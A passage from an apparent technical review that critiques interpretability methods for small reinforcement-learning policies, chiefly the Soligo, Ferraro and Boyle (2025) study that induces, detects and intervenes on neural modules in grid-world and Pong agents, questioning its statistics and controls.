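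Removing a few weights is a weak test of a ranking when the policy has redundant weights. If 5% of a policy's weights are essential and the rest can go, ten random weights miss all the essential ones about 60% of the time, so even a random ranking would often find ten "unimportant" weights whose removal does no harm. Removing a few top-ranked weights may also do no harm, even if the ranking is right, because other weights can compensate. Keeping only the top-ranked weights is a test that is harder to pass by chance, especially at sizes where random sets fail. Most of the pruning studies allowed further training, so they can't supply those sizes for a finished policy. A tester should first measure them with random deletions.

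### Finding modules in the weight graph

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, studied weight graphs without training an explainer. They trained policies to form separate modules, found the modules automatically, and tested their claims about what each one did by changing its weights and running the policy.

The agents were trained in three small grid worlds. In one, the agent goes to the correct key. In the other two, it reaches a goal while avoiding moving obstacles, in two or three dimensions. The only reward is 1 for success, so the average return equals the success rate. Each policy has two hidden layers of 32 units.

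Soligo and colleagues gave every unit a position on a plane and added a penalty for long connections:

L_cc = λ Σ log((dᵢⱼ − d_s)|wᵢⱼ| + 1),

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between units i and j, and d_s is 0.95. A weight of 1 costs 0.05 between units directly above each other and 0.38 across the full width of the network. The logarithm also makes one large weight cheaper than two weights of half the size, which favours fewer connections.

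During training, the method repeatedly swaps the positions of strongly connected units with others in their layer if this lowers the penalty. Near the end, it deletes weights smaller than 1% of the largest in their layer, along with weakly connected units, and finishes training without the penalty.

To find modules, Soligo and colleagues adapted the Louvain algorithm, which groups nodes so that connections within groups are stronger than chance would produce. The standard version often split a neural module between layers, partly because each layer connects only to its neighbours. Their version groups the hidden and output units first and then assigns each input to the group it connects to most strongly. It then merges neighbouring groups for as long as this raises the sum of two scores:

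- Isolation is the share of a module's total connection weight that stays inside the module.
- Correlation alignment measures how well the modules match groups of units whose activity rises and falls together.

Merging raised isolation by 16.8% on average and alignment by 33.7%. However, isolation has a weakness in ReLU networks: it depends on scale. In the example policy, a module of x1 and h1 has an isolation of 2.0 / (2.0 + 0.5) = 0.8. After the rescaling in the first section, its isolation rises to 0.998, although the policy behaves exactly as before.

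The penalty produced modules that each handled movement along one axis. At the penalty strength where modules appeared, return fell by 11.4% and 12.5% in the two obstacle tasks and by 0.8% in the key task. The networks had 89% to 96.5% fewer parameters than those trained without the penalty.

Soligo and colleagues then changed one module at a time and ran 10,000 episodes. They used two interventions, saturation, which set all the module's parameters to −50 to disable it, and negation, which reversed their signs. The table shows the results for a policy that had a return of 0.77 in the three-dimensional task before any change.

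| Module's axis | Share of moves along axis: original | After saturation | After negation | Return after saturation | Return after negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| forward/backward | 36% | 6% | 84% | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| left/right | 43% | 6% | 97% | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| up/down | 21% | 6% | 90% | 0.53 | 0.39 |

Saturating a module nearly stopped the agent from moving along its axis, while negating it made the agent move along that axis most of the time, but badly. Soligo and colleagues report that return fell by an average of 36% after saturation and 73% after negation, although the returns in the table give 40% for saturation. They conclude that negation does more damage, which holds for the policy in the table. But saturation did more damage in a key-task policy with a weaker penalty, where returns fell from 0.99 to 0.40 and 0.16 after saturation, and to 0.57 and 0.49 after negation.

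They also argue that the remaining modules still make good decisions, because the share of actions that ended in failure didn't rise in the obstacle tasks. But an agent that can't reach its goal may wander for up to 100 steps, and the extra actions lower that share. For the policy in the table, the failure rate per episode rose from 23% to between 47% and 60%.

Saturation is also a more drastic change than switching a module off. Suppose both weights in the example policy's h1 chain become −50. At x1 = 1, h1 outputs zero and the chain adds nothing to z. At x1 = −1, h1 outputs 50 and the chain adds −2,500, which forces the agent left. In a ReLU policy, setting almost any weights that feed an action to −50 could suppress that action, whether or not they form a meaningful module.

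The experiment therefore gives good evidence that each module controls the actions on its axis, but weaker evidence that the algorithm found the right boundaries. Soligo and colleagues report no control with random groups of weights. A fair control would use groups the same size as the modules, with equally strong connections to the same actions, and test zeroing and mean replacement as well as saturation.

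They also trained a policy to play Pong, which needs movement along only one axis, and the policy formed a single module. It won every game with 37 parameters, compared with 435 in the full network. The remaining connections showed that the policy relied heavily on the opponent's position, which predicts the ball's position because this opponent follows the ball. Retrained policies that couldn't see the opponent also won every game at some penalty strengths.
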